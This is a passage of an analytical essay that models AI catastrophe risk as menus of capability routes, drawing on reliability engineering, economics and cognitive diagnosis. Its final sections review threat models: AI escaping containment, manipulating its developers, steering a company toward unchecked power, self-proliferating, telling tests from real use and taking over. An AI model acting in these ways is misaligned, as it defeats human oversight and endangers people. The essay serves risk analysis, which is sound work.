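Multiplying the probabilities of a route's requirements may therefore underestimate how often the route is open, and multiplying the routes' probabilities of being closed may underestimate how often they are all closed. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence makes both errors, which partly cancel because the first lowers the estimate of overall risk and the second raises it. These products are not necessarily underestimates if some capabilities trade off, for example if training that improves one skill damages another.

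Perfect correlation is an extreme case. For a milder one, suppose that a system's general ability is either low or high, with equal probability. A low-ability system meets each requirement with probability 0.3 and a high-ability system with probability 0.7, independently once the ability is known, so the average is still 0.5. The risk is now 9% for one route, 43% for ten and 61% for 100, and it is lower than the risk for independent requirements once there are 24 or more routes. The 61% is the average of 22% for a low-ability system and almost 100% for a high-ability one. With about 100 routes, finding out how able the system is would improve the risk estimate far more than finding out whether there are 100 routes or 120.

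### Routes that overlap

Routes can also be open or closed together because they need the same capability. Suppose that every route has one shared requirement, which the system meets with probability 0.5, and four requirements of its own with the same probability. The risk is

P = 0.5 × [1 − (15/16)^n],

which is 24% for ten routes and 49.9% for 100. It never exceeds 50%, because half the time the system lacks the shared capability and no route is open. If the system had only a 5% chance of meeting the shared requirement, the risk could not exceed 5% even with a million routes.

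A capability that every route requires is a blocking set with one member, and larger blocking sets also limit the risk. A system that lacks every capability in a blocking set can't complete any route, so the risk can't be higher than the chance that the system has at least one of them. This is true however the capabilities are correlated.

The limit applies only if *every* route has the shared requirement. Adding one separate route with five requirements, none of them the shared one, raises the limit from 50% to just under 52%. Adding 22 such routes raises it to 75%. Someone who relies on a shared requirement therefore has to be confident that every route has it.

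On many menus, some routes overlap and others don't. Reliability engineers have a method that gives an upper and a lower bound in such cases. *Bounds for coherent reliability structures* (Koutras, Papastavridis and Petakos, 1996) credits it to a 1963 paper by Esary and Proschan. The method was designed for machines with independent parts, but it also applies to a menu if a "working" machine means an open route.

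- For the upper bound, treat the routes as if they were separate. Work out each route's chance of being closed, multiply these chances together, and subtract the result from 1.
- For the lower bound, treat the minimal blocking sets as if they were separate. For each set, work out the chance that the system has at least one of its members, and multiply these chances together.

In the three-route example, (A and B) or (C and D) or (A and E), each capability is independently present with probability 0.5. The first and third routes both require A, so at least one of them is open if the system has A and at least one of B and E. The probability of that is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. The route (C and D) is open with probability 0.25. The exact risk is therefore 1 − 0.625 × 0.75, or about 53%.

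Treating the routes as independent gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.75^3, or 58%. The blocking sets {A, C} and {A, D} each have a 3/4 chance of containing a capability that the system has, and {B, C, E} and {B, D, E} each have a 7/8 chance. Multiplying these four probabilities gives a lower bound of 43%.

Treating overlapping routes as separate overstates the risk because one closed route makes it more likely that others are closed. If (A and B) is closed, the system is more likely to lack A, so the chance that (A and E) is also closed rises from 75% to 83%. The error is small in this example but can be large. For 100 routes of five requirements that all share one requirement, treating the routes as separate gives a risk of 96%, while the true risk is 49.9%.

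| Chance of having each capability | Lower bound | Exact risk | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 53% | 58% |
| 0.9 | 97.8% | 97.9% | 99.3% |

The upper bound is close to the truth when the system probably lacks most of the capabilities, because two routes are then rarely open at once and counting them as separate adds little error. The lower bound is close when the system probably has most of the capabilities. Esary and colleagues similarly note that the lower bound works well for machines with reliable parts.

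The upper bound can fail if the capabilities are correlated. Suppose a single route has five requirements, each with a 50% chance of being met, and either all are met or none are. Multiplying gives a 3% risk, although the true risk is 50%. The bound still holds, by the inequalities for associated variables, if the analyst uses each route's true chance of being open instead of multiplying the probabilities of its requirements. But estimating that chance means knowing how the requirements are correlated.

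### Common causes

When engineers worry about correlation, they mostly worry about *common-cause failure*, in which a single event disables several parts at once. Suppose a plant has ten backup pumps, each with a 1% chance of failing when needed, and is in danger only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of that is 1 in 10^20. But if 1% of each pump's failures come from a shared cause that disables all ten, such as a flood, the chance is about 1 in 10,000. Almost all of that risk comes from the flood, so an eleventh pump would make practically no difference. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* that nuclear engineers still treat such failures as important contributors to risk.

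A single advance could supply several of the capabilities that an AI system probably lacks. Suppose a route to catastrophe has five requirements, and a future system has a 10% chance of meeting each one. If the requirements are independent, the route has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being open. But suppose the 10% for each requirement includes a 1% chance of some general advance, such as a better training method, that would meet all five at once. The route then has at least a 1% chance of being open, a thousand times the first estimate. Having 100 separate routes instead of one would raise the risk only from 1.0% to 1.1% if the same advance would open them all.

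The argument that a catastrophe is very unlikely because it requires many unlikely things is weaker if one development could bring them all about. The probability of that development then matters much more than the number of things required. A common cause can also block every route at once. If all the routes need computing power from the same data centres, for example, shutting those data centres down would close them all.

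### A system with a known profile

The probability p can represent uncertainty about which capabilities a system has. The same questions arise when we know the system's capabilities but not the set of routes. Suppose there are ten relevant capabilities and a system has exactly six. Each route requires four of the ten, chosen at random.

There are 210 ways to choose four capabilities from ten, and 15 ways to choose four from the system's six. A random route is therefore open with probability 15/210, or about 7%. With ten random routes, the chance that at least one is open is 1 − (195/210)^10, or about 52%. With fifty routes, it is about 98%.

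Setting p to 0.6 in the earlier formula gives 0.6^4, or 13%, for a single route, which is too high. Each match between a capability the route needs and one the system has uses up one of the system's six, so the next match is less likely. The correct calculation is 6/10 × 5/9 × 4/8 × 3/7.

| Capabilities the system has (of ten) | One random route | Ten random routes | Fifty random routes |
|---|---|---|---|
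| 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 5% | 21% |
| 5 | 2% | 21% | 70% |
| 6 | 7% | 52% | 98% |
| 7 | 17% | 84% | Almost 100% |

On a random menu, the risk depends on how many capabilities a system has, so it is the same whichever six the system has. A system with hacking but not persuasion poses the same risk as one with persuasion but not hacking, if they are otherwise alike. A strength therefore fully offsets a weakness on average, even though each route requires all of its capabilities.

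This fails if every route requires more capabilities than the system has. For example, a system with three capabilities can't complete any route that needs four, so if all routes need at least four, the risk is zero however many routes there are.

Offsetting also fails if the routes aren't spread evenly over the capabilities. Suppose every route needs capability A and three of the other nine, chosen at random, and two systems each have six of the ten capabilities. The first system has A, so a random route is open to it with probability 10/84, and ten routes give it a 72% chance of at least one open route. The second lacks A, so its risk is zero and would stay zero until it acquired A, whatever other capabilities it gained.

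### Uncertainty about capabilities and luck in an attempt

The statement "the system meets this requirement with probability 0.5" could mean that nobody knows whether the system has the capability and the evidence is evenly balanced, or that the system is known to manage the step about half the time. Both readings give the same risk for a single attempt along one route, but very different risks for repeated attempts.

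If a route has five steps and the system succeeds at each one half the time, independently of the other steps and of earlier attempts, a single attempt at the whole route succeeds 3% of the time. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 96%. This is the original formula with attempts in place of routes. If the 0.5 is instead the probability that the system has each of five required capabilities, the chance stays at 3% even after 100 attempts, because a system that lacks a capability lacks it every time. Running a thousand copies of the system wouldn't help either, since they would all lack the same capabilities.

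In practice, it may be uncertain both whether a route is open to a system and whether an attempt along it would succeed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the route is open, and that each attempt along an open route succeeds 20% of the time. The probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is then 0.1 × (1 − 0.8^10), or about 9%, and further attempts cannot raise it above 10%. Uncertainty about the profile thus limits how much risk can rise with more attempts, just as a shared requirement limits how much it can rise with more routes.

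An analyst therefore needs different evidence for each. Benchmarks can help reduce uncertainty about the profile, since Jackson and colleagues report that they are most useful for showing whether a capability exists. They do not measure how likely anyone is to use the capability or how serious the consequences would be. Failed attempts are evidence about both the profile and the odds of success in a single attempt. In the last example, ten failures in a row would lower the probability that the route is open from 10% to about 1%. They would not change the estimate for a route whose requirements are independent of the first one's.

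## What have economics and psychometrics found about choosing among fixed recipes?

Economists and test theorists have both studied choice among fixed recipes. Economists wanted to know how an economy can replace workers with machines if each way of making something requires a fixed mix of the two. Test theorists wanted to work out which skills a pupil has when a problem can be solved in more than one way.

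### Techniques with fixed proportions

A *Leontief technique* uses its inputs in fixed proportions, so a surplus of one input goes to waste. If it can get p units of output from each unit of labour and q from each unit of capital, then

output = min(p × labour, q × capital).

A second truck without a second driver delivers nothing. This is the weakest-link rule of a single route, with output in place of danger.

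A *Cobb-Douglas function* multiplies its inputs, each raised to a fixed power. For example, if output = √(labour × capital), a firm that halves its capital can keep the same output by doubling its labour. Economists often use these functions to describe whole economies. The geometric mean that Fourati applied to AI models is also a Cobb-Douglas function.

In the mid-1950s, the economist Hendrik Houthakker showed that an industry's total output can be a Cobb-Douglas function of its inputs even when every firm in it uses a Leontief technique. Jones (2004) summarises the argument in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*. The industry has many firms, each with its own technique and a limited capacity, and the result holds if the techniques' productivities follow a Pareto distribution. Under a Pareto distribution, the chance of exceeding a value z falls as a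 power of z, such as 1/z or 1/z², so very high values are rare but far more common than in a distribution like that of human height.

Houthakker's model adds up the output of many firms, whereas a catastrophe needs only one open route. Jones's own model is a closer parallel because it has a single producer who picks the best technique available. Growiec (2006), in *A New Class of Production Functions*, illustrates this choice with a transport company. A company with plenty of capital but few drivers should use large, heavy trucks, while one with many drivers but little capital should use small, fast ones. The company can substitute between drivers and capital by changing trucks, even if no single type of truck allows it.

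### The best of many techniques

Suppose a producer with L units of labour and K units of capital knows N techniques. For any z of at least 1, each technique's labour productivity exceeds z with probability 1/z^a, and its capital productivity exceeds z with probability 1/z^b. The two productivities are independent.

- A technique yields more than y only if its labour productivity exceeds y/L and its capital productivity exceeds y/K.
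- The chance of both is (L/y)^a × (K/y)^b, which equals L^a K^b / y^(a+b).
- Among N techniques, the expected number that yield more than y is N L^a K^b / y^(a+b).
- The best technique's output is typically close to the value of y at which this expected number is 1.

Solving for y gives

y = (N L^a K^b)^(1/(a+b)),

which is a Cobb-Douglas function. Jones derives the full distribution of the best output and finds that its average is this expression times a constant, provided that a + b is greater than 1.

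With a = b = 1, the formula becomes y = √(N × L × K).

| Techniques | Labour | Capital | Typical best output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 100 | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| 400 | 10 | 10 | 200 |
| 400 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Halving capital and doubling labour leaves output unchanged, while quadrupling the number of techniques doubles output. But a producer with no capital makes nothing, however many techniques there are, because every technique requires some capital. Adding a single technique that used only labour would change the last row. Similarly, some routes to AI catastrophe may well not require a given capability.

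The formula also fails when a producer has far more of one input than the other. With 100 techniques, one unit of capital and 100 of labour, the typical best output is about 100. Raising labour to 10,000 should give 1,000 under the formula, but output stays at about 100 because nearly every technique already has more labour than it can use, so only capital limits output. In this example, strengths can offset weaknesses only while the larger input is less than about N times the smaller one, and beyond that the weakest-link rule applies again.

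Additional techniques raise output less when each technique needs more inputs. If every technique needs n inputs and all the exponents are 1, the typical best output is the nth root of the product of all the inputs and N, the number of techniques. Doubling that output then takes 2^n times as many techniques, or four times as many for two inputs and 1,024 times for ten.

Jones also used a simulation to check whether the result depends on perfectly rigid techniques. The simulated techniques allowed a little substitution, and the producer could combine two at a time. The theoretical exponent on capital was 1/3, and the estimate across 1,000 simulated cases, each with about 500 techniques, was 0.325.

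### From techniques to routes

If we treat a fixed level of output, y, as the danger mark, each technique becomes a route. A technique with labour productivity p and capital productivity q reaches y only if labour is at least y/p and capital is at least y/q. These are the route's two thresholds, and higher productivity lowers them.

When both Pareto exponents are 1, the thresholds are spread evenly between zero and y. Suppose each route's thresholds for capabilities A and B are drawn at random between 0 and 10. The chance that a route is open to a system then depends only on the product of the system's two capability levels. A system at level 5 in both meets each threshold half the time, so each route has a 25% chance of being open. A system at 2.5 in A and 10 in B has the same chance, because it meets the first threshold a quarter of the time and the second always.

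The table gives the chance that at least one of the ten routes is open. In the last column, every route requires at least 3 on both capabilities.

| Profile (A, B) | Thresholds from 0 to 10 | Thresholds from 3 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 94% | 57% |
| (4, 7) | 96% | 57% |
| (2.5, 10) | 94% | 0% |

With the minimum of 3, strengths still offset weaknesses, but only through the part of each capability above 3. The profile (5, 5) is above the minimum by 2 and 2, and (4, 7) is above it by 1 and 4. The risk is the same because 2 × 2 and 1 × 4 both equal 4. If a system is below the minimum on either capability, strength in the other does not make up for it.

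The Cobb-Douglas result therefore depends on some routes requiring almost nothing. In economics, Agaltsov, Molchanov and Shananin (2018), in *Inverse problems in models of resource distribution*, describe Houthakker's distribution as having a "horn of plenty" because it likewise includes techniques that need hardly any inputs. They see this as a reason to criticize the popular Cobb-Douglas function.

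Jones defends the Pareto assumption with data on patents and scientific publications. One study of German and American patents found that a Pareto distribution fits the most valuable ones well, although a lognormal distribution, which has a thinner tail, seems to fit the full range better. Jones also cites a model by Samuel Kortum in which research can sustain steady exponential growth only if the chance of beating the best existing idea by 5% stays the same however good that idea is, which requires a Pareto tail. Neither argument applies to routes to catastrophe, because patent values are not evidence of how little skill the easiest attack requires, and there is no steady growth in catastrophes to explain.

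The shape of the tail makes a large difference. Suppose the chance that a productivity exceeds z is e^(−z), which falls much faster than any power of z. The same steps as before now give

y = ln(N) × L × K / (L + K),

which is proportional to the harmonic mean of the inputs. If labour and capital start out equal and capital is then halved, no amount of extra labour can restore the original output. Going from 100 techniques to 400 raises output by 30% instead of doubling it. Both versions have the same number of strict, independent techniques, so a large number of strict recipes isn't enough to produce a Cobb-Douglas function.

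### When easy requirements go together

Jones also assumes that a technique's productivity with labour is independent of its productivity with capital. Growiec points out that Jones gives no reason for this, and Growiec replaces the assumption with a parameter δ for how the two are related, where δ = 0 means independence. If δ is positive, techniques that make good use of labour also tend to make good use of capital, and if δ is negative, they tend to make poor use of it.

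Growiec finds that when the two productivities of Leontief techniques have the same Pareto exponent, a, the aggregate has a constant elasticity of substitution of 1/(1 + aδ). This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. It is zero for a Leontief technique, one for Cobb-Douglas and infinite for perfect substitutes. The aggregate is a weighted version of the generalized mean from the introduction, with p = −aδ. The table applies this to a producer that starts with equal amounts of labour and capital and then loses half its capital, with a = 1 and equal weights on the two inputs.

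| δ | Elasticity of substitution | Type of mean | Labour needed to keep output unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2 | p = 0.5 | 1.7 times as much |
| 0 | 1 | Geometric (Cobb-Douglas) | 2 times as much |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | p = −0.5 | 2.9 times as much |
| 1 | 0.5 | Harmonic | No amount is enough |

As δ rises further, the aggregate approaches the minimum. As aδ falls towards −1, it approaches the ordinary average.

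This is the same contrast as between a spread-out and a clustered staircase of routes. If δ is strongly positive, some techniques are good all round and the rest are poor all round, so a producer short of capital has nothing better to switch to. If δ is negative, some techniques economise on labour and others on capital. The corresponding question for routes to catastrophe is whether a route that requires little hacking skill tends to require more of something else, or whether some routes are easy all round and others hard. Growiec had no evidence on how productivities are related, even for ordinary production.

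Growiec also finds that when δ is negative, better techniques eventually stop appearing, because any further gain with one input would mean a loss with the other. More searching would then add little, however much substitution the existing techniques allow.

### What an industry of fixed techniques cannot do

Agaltsov and colleagues study the reverse problem of finding a distribution of fixed techniques that could produce a given aggregate. They use Houthakker's setting, in which each technique has limited capacity and the industry divides its inputs among the techniques to maximize output.

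They report that such an industry can produce functions with a constant elasticity of substitution if doubling all the inputs less than doubles the output, but not if it exactly doubles the output (constant returns to scale). The inputs can have any degree of substitution except perfect substitution.

Prices help to explain the first limit. If oil and gas were perfect substitutes, the industry would use only whichever was cheaper. But a plant that can run only on oil, and makes a profit at today's oil price, will keep running even if gas becomes slightly cheaper than oil. The second limit comes from capacity. Once the best plants are full, the industry can grow only by using worse ones.

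Agaltsov and colleagues also give an example of two industries whose products are useful only together, such as car engines and the rest of the car. Both industries use the same two resources. The first has one technique and the second has two, and the relative prices of the resources determine which of those two is cheaper. On either side of the relative price at which the second industry switches, the pair behaves like a single industry with fixed techniques, but a different one on each side, so no single distribution of techniques describes the pair at all prices.

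These limits mostly don't apply to menus of routes. They arise because plants have limited capacity and their outputs add up, whereas a menu depends only on its best route. By the general theorem on menus, a menu can reproduce an ordinary average exactly, even though an average treats its inputs as perfect substitutes. Menus can also be combined. If a catastrophe needs one item from each of two menus, listing every pair gives a single longer menu. The limits would matter more for harm that builds up from many attacks competing for the same resources.

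### Exam questions that need every skill

In psychometrics, *cognitive diagnosis models* use pupils' right and wrong answers to estimate which skills each pupil has. One of the best known is the DINA model, short for "deterministic input, noisy 'and' gate". Experts first list the skills each question requires. A pupil should answer correctly if they have all of those skills, and incorrectly otherwise.

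The "noise" comes from slips and guesses. A pupil with every required skill slips with probability s, and so answers correctly with probability 1 − s. A pupil who lacks at least one required skill guesses correctly with probability g. A pupil who lacks one of these skills therefore has the same chance of a right answer as a pupil who lacks them all. *Non-identifiability, equivalence classes, and attribute-specific classification in Q-matrix based Cognitive Diagnosis Models* (2013) describes this model as well suited to subjects such as mathematics, where a right answer depends on using all the required skills together.

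But many mathematics problems have more than one solution method. De la Torre and Douglas (2008), in *Model Evaluation and Multiple Strategies in Cognitive Diagnosis*, extended the DINA model to allow for this. One of their examples is the subtraction 4 4/12 − 2 7/12, which pupils can do in two ways.

- **Borrowing:** Rewrite 4 4/12 as 3 16/12, subtract the whole numbers and the fractions separately to get 1 9/12, and simplify to 1 3/4. This requires basic fraction subtraction, simplifying, separating whole numbers from fractions, and borrowing.
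- **Converting:** Rewrite the problem as 52/12 − 31/12, which is 21/12, and simplify to 1 3/4. This requires basic fraction subtraction, simplifying, and converting mixed numbers to fractions.

The question has two strict routes, which share two required skills. A pupil who can't borrow can still convert, but one who can't do basic fraction subtraction can't use either route. In the model, a pupil counts as able to answer if they have all the skills for at least one route. This is the max-of-min rule from the introduction, applied to skills that are either present or absent.

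### Two strategies or one?

De la Torre and Douglas fitted both models to 2,144 middle-school pupils' answers to 15 fraction-subtraction questions. The single-strategy model used the five skills that the borrowing method requires across the whole test, while the two-strategy model used seven skills.

The single-strategy model did slightly better. It scored 41,873 on the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises complexity, against 41,889 for the two-strategy model (lower is better). De la Torre and Douglas regard a gap of this size as strong evidence for the simpler model. They suggest that one strategy may have been dominant, or that they were wrong to assume the same slip and guess rates for both strategies. The result doesn't show that pupils had only one method available.

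The question 2 − 1/3 stands out. Under the single-strategy model, an estimated 17% of pupils without the required skills guessed the right answer. Adding a second strategy to the model lowered the estimate to 6%. Some of the apparent guessers may have used the other method, or the experts may have listed a skill that the question didn't need.

When de la Torre and Douglas simulated answers from two strategies but fitted a model with only one, the estimated guess rates were too high for many questions, because the model treated correct answers from the omitted strategy as lucky guesses. Similarly, an AI system that succeeds at a task it supposedly lacks the skills for may have used a route that nobody listed.

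Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Multiple Strategic Problem Solving Behaviors in Educational Psychology Research*, tried a more flexible two-strategy model on 528 pupils' answers to 15 fraction-subtraction questions. They gave each strategy its own slip and guess rates and estimated which strategy each pupil used. The single-strategy model again fitted best. On a criterion where lower is better, it scored 5,941, against 6,652 for the new model and 7,306 for the earlier two-strategy one. The new model assigned 432 pupils to the first strategy and 96 to the second, but this is weak evidence that those 96 used the second strategy, because the model fitted worse than one without it. In simulations with 1,000 test-takers, whichever of the three models had generated the data scored best on average. The criterion can therefore detect a second strategy, at least when pupils behave as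 one of the models describes.

### Having a strategy and choosing it

De la Torre and Douglas assume in their two-strategy model that pupils can identify a strategy that works for them. Later models relax this assumption. *Cognitive diagnosis models for multiple strategies* (2019) presents a general model in which the skills within a strategy can combine conjunctively, disjunctively or additively. The model also allows three ways of choosing a strategy, known as maximising, probability-matching and over-matching.

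Suppose a pupil would succeed 90% of the time with one strategy and 30% of the time with another. A pupil who maximises always uses the better strategy and succeeds 90% of the time. A pupil who probability-matches chooses each strategy in proportion to its chance of success, using the better one three-quarters of the time and the other one-quarter, and succeeds 75% of the time overall. A pupil who over-matches uses the better strategy more than three-quarters of the time but not always, and so succeeds between 75% and 90% of the time.

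The two pupils have identical skills, so their results differ only because of how they choose. *Modeling Multiple Problem-Solving Strategies and Strategy Shift in Cognitive Diagnosis for Growth* separates skill from strategy choice so that teachers can tell which pupils need help choosing a strategy and which need help carrying it out. It also allows for pupils changing strategies over time.

An AI system, or a person using one, could similarly fail to notice an open route or prefer a worse one. Poor choices would lower the chance of catastrophe without closing any route. This protection is fragile because choosing better may not require any new capability, just as a pupil can learn to choose better without learning any new mathematical skill. The cautious assumption is that attackers choose the best route open to them. Exam models also leave out whether anyone makes an attempt, because nearly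 all pupils in an exam are trying to get the right answer, whereas most people and AI systems are not trying to cause a catastrophe.

### Can answers reveal the rule?

If a question can be solved by several strict strategies, its results may look like those of a single method in which skills make up for each other, and sometimes the two are impossible to tell apart. For example, a menu that accepts any two of three skills makes the same prediction for every pupil as a points system that requires two points, so no number of answers to such a question could show which description is right.

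Other menus can be distinguished from a points system by their success rates. Suppose a task requires (A and B) or (C and D), with slip and guess rates of 10%. Pupils with only A and B, or only C and D, succeed 90% of the time, but pupils with only A and C, or only B and D, succeed 10% of the time. No points system can reproduce this pattern, for the same reason that none could reproduce the three-route example.

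Detecting this pattern requires enough pupils with uneven skills, because pupils who have all four skills, or none, give no information about how the skills combine. In the models that de la Torre and Douglas fitted to the fraction data, every skill is strongly linked to one general ability, so pupils with very uneven skills are probably scarce.

The choice of questions matters as well. De la Torre and Douglas describe a test of five skills with two strategies per question. There are 32 possible combinations of skills, but the test could sort pupils into only 16 groups, even if nobody slipped or guessed. Reassigning the second strategy's requirements to different questions raised this to 23.

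A deeper difficulty is that the answer depends on what counts as a skill. Von Davier (2011) shows in *Equivalency of the DINA Model and a Constrained General Diagnostic Model* that the DINA model is equivalent to a compensatory model with redefined skills. For example, take a question that requires A and B, and define a new skill as "having both A and B". The question now requires only one skill, so a compensatory model, which adds skills together, can describe it. R Documentation's *equivalent.dina* describes software that does this kind of conversion, which lengthens the list of skills. Heller, Stefanutti and colleagues (2015) prove a different equivalence in *On the Link between Cognitive Diagnostic Models and Knowledge Space Theory*, between the multiple-strategy DINA model and a model from a separate tradition of research on what learners know.

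Answers alone therefore cannot establish whether skills combine in a "strict" or "compensatory" way. An analyst has to fix the list of skills first and have a way to measure each one separately. The same is true of AI capabilities. Whether hacking skill can make up for poor planning depends partly on whether "hacking" already includes the planning that a long intrusion requires.

Attempts at catastrophe would also provide far less data than an exam. De la Torre and Douglas had 2,144 pupils, enough to estimate a guess rate to within about one percentage point and so distinguish 17% from 6%. With ten attempts, a success rate of 17% would produce no successes 16% of the time, and a rate of 6% would produce none 54% of the time. Ten failures would therefore favour the lower rate but would be far from enough to rule out the higher one.

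## Which routes have been described, and what do they have in common?

Since at least the 2010s, researchers have described specific ways AI could cause a catastrophe. They rarely state how much of each capability each one requires, so turning their lists into sets of routes with defined requirements takes some interpretation.

### A fault tree for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for one kind of catastrophe. People build a "seed AI" that can improve itself, and it leads to a superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. The superintelligence then takes control from humanity and causes great harm. Six conditions must all hold:

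- Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence.
- Somebody builds a seed AI.
- Containment fails, so the superintelligence gains enough power to dominate the world.
- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the superintelligence from acting unsafely.

At this level of the tree, every condition is required, so preventing any one of them prevents the catastrophe. The alternatives are at lower levels. A seed AI has seven possible sources, including a network of AIs that becomes generally intelligent, an AI specialized in self-improvement, and an emulation of a whole human brain. Its takeoff, or growth into a superintelligence, can be fast or slow, and either kind can come from more hardware, better hardware or better software, making six possibilities. The superintelligence can then escape containment, or its developers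 may never have contained it.

Multiplying these gives 7 × 6 × 2 = 84 combinations. This assumes that both the limits on takeoff and the containment of the superintelligence must fail. Barrett and Baum join the two with "or" in one place and "and" in another, but only "and" fits their definition of containment. Three of the seven sources are catch-alls such as "other seed AI", so 36 of the 84 combinations include an unspecified step. All 84 share the other four conditions, so the chance of catastrophe can't exceed the chance of the least likely of those four.

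Few of the six conditions are capabilities of an AI system. Whether somebody builds a seed AI depends on people, and whether containment fails depends on both how skilled the AI is and how careful its developers are. The tree therefore covers more than a list of routes does, but it gives less detail about what the AI must be able to do.

Barrett and Baum also left two gates undecided, marking them "AND/OR?". One concerns four kinds of safety measure that designers could build into a seed AI: safe goals, stable goals, openness to training during takeoff, and anything else. It is an AND gate if any one measure is enough to keep the AI safe, because all four must then fail before its goals become unsafe. If the AI needs all four, a single failure is enough and the gate is an OR. For instance, safe goals may be useless if they change during takeoff. The same question applies to the other gate,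 which covers measures taken before takeoff and measures taken during it.

The choice of gate can affect the result more than the input probabilities do. Suppose each of the four measures has a 20% chance of failing, independently of the others. The chance of unsafe goals is then 0.16% with an AND gate and 59% with an OR gate. Barrett and Baum propose running the model with each combination of gates and perhaps giving each combination a probability. The gates they leave undecided concern safety measures, but an analyst could be just as unsure whether a route requires both hacking and persuasion or only one of them.

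### Crucial capabilities

In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala argues that an AI need not be superintelligent to pose a catastrophic risk. People worry about superintelligence because it would have the abilities needed to take over the world, so an AI with only those abilities would be just as worrying. Sotala calls them *crucial capabilities* and focuses on three that could do major damage: social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. Sotala thinks many different combinations of capabilities, including some that nobody knows about yet, could be as dangerous as superintelligence.

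Sotala argues that an AI only has to be superhuman in the dimensions of intelligence that matter, in reply to people who say that intelligence has many dimensions and an AI is unlikely to be superhuman in all of them. The reply is logically sound, but how much it should worry anyone depends on how many combinations of capabilities would be enough and how demanding they are. Sotala doesn't list these combinations and says that the three capabilities are not a comprehensive answer.

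Sotala also explains why thresholds are hard to state. The level of skill in biological warfare that would pose a major risk depends on how good the world's biological defences are. In some positions, no special skill is needed. For example, a person authorised to use a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence.

An AI's position could also make escape unnecessary, so not all of Sotala's routes require skill at escaping. In Sotala's table of alternatives, an AI can escape by manipulating people or exploiting a technical weakness, but its developers can also release it for profit, for ideological reasons, out of desperation or because they trust it. The AI can also stay confined while people follow all its advice. In one of Sotala's scenarios, Google relies on an AI adviser that nudges it towards ever more power, until nobody can stop the company.

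Another scenario involves many AIs that are not especially capable. Each attacks early because it expects a stronger rival to act first, and some do catastrophic damage before people contain them. Sotala therefore sets the bar below world domination, at enough of an advantage to threaten serious global damage and ten million or more deaths. Lowering the bar can only add routes, and much weaker systems may be able to take the added ones.

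### Four takeover scenarios

The website TakeOverBench comes closer to a menu in the strict sense, because it lists the capabilities that each of its scenarios requires. Otto (2026) announced it in January 2026 in *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, on behalf of PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and the Existential Risk Observatory, which informs the public about threats to humanity's survival.

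The site draws on nine dangerous capabilities from *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues. TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks* page gives definitions for most of them, which in brief are:

- **Cyber-offence:** finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems without being detected.
- **Deception:** the one capability for which the site has no benchmark.
- **Persuasion and manipulation:** changing people's beliefs and getting them to do things they otherwise wouldn't.
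- **Political strategy:** planning how to gain and use political influence.
- **Weapons acquisition:** which the site divides into chemical and biological weapons.
- **Long-horizon planning:** making plans with many dependent steps and adapting them to obstacles.
- **AI development:** building new AI systems or improving existing ones.
- **Situational awareness:** knowing that it is an AI model, and telling tests from real use.
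- **Self-proliferation:** breaking out of its local environment and obtaining the money and computing power to run elsewhere.

The site then presents four takeover scenarios of its own and links them to these capabilities. The front page shortens the two longest lists, ending them with "and 3 more" and "and 2 more".

| Scenario | Capabilities named on the front page | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Situational awareness, long-horizon planning, cyber-offence, self-proliferation | 3 |
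| Persuasion and manipulation | Situational awareness, long-horizon planning, cyber-offence, self-proliferation | 2 |
| Collusion among AIs in powerful positions | Situational awareness, long-horizon planning, political strategy | None |
| Self-improvement | AI development | None |

Three of the four scenarios (weapons, persuasion and collusion) require both long-horizon planning and situational awareness, so a system that lacks either can't follow them. It could still follow the self-improvement scenario, unless it also lacks skill in AI development. AI development therefore forms a blocking set with either long-horizon planning or situational awareness.

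Every blocking set for this menu must include AI development, because the self-improvement scenario requires nothing else. The named capabilities give two blocking sets, each made up of AI development, political strategy and either cyber-offence or self-proliferation. A system that lacks all three capabilities in either set has no open route. The five unnamed items can't invalidate these results, because adding a requirement never makes a route easier, but they could produce more blocking sets. For example, if political strategy is one of the unnamed items in both lists, then lacking AI development and political strategy is enough to block every route.

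All these blocking sets apply to an AI that acts on its own initiative. A person who uses an AI model to help make a biological weapon doesn't need the model to know that it is a model, and can do the long-term planning themselves.

### Does any system lack these capabilities?

A blocking set protects only against systems that lack the capabilities in it. The site's *Benchmarks* page has listed best scores of 85% for situational awareness, 61% for AI development and 12% for long-horizon planning. The low planning score suggests, but does not establish, that weak planning blocks three of the routes.

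But the 12% depends on an arbitrary scale. It is based on the longest tasks that a model can complete half the time, as measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. The site originally set 100% at eight hours. After Otto announced the site, Thomas Kwa of METR commented that METR does not consider eight hours enough for a takeover and suggested 40, which Kwa later described as an initial guess at a warning threshold. The site adopted 40 within a week. On the new scale, 12% is just under five hours, which would have been 60% on the old one.

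The figure may also be out of date. It is for one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and the site lists it as not updated for four months.

Otto acknowledges that nobody knows the levels at which takeover becomes possible, and that researchers don't always know how to measure them with benchmarks. The scores also come from different tests, so a model that scores 85% on one and 61% on another isn't necessarily closer to the dangerous level on the first. The site therefore supports a claim about which capability gaps would block all four scenarios, but it can't establish that any current system has those gaps.

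The scenarios may also need things that no AI capability can supply. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that AI can generate propaganda at scale but needs an audience and access to platforms to gain political influence. Similarly, good laboratory guidance doesn't replace biological materials and physical experiments. If a route requires one of these, controlling access to it can block the route even when the AI has every capability the route requires.

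### Four scenarios or fewer?

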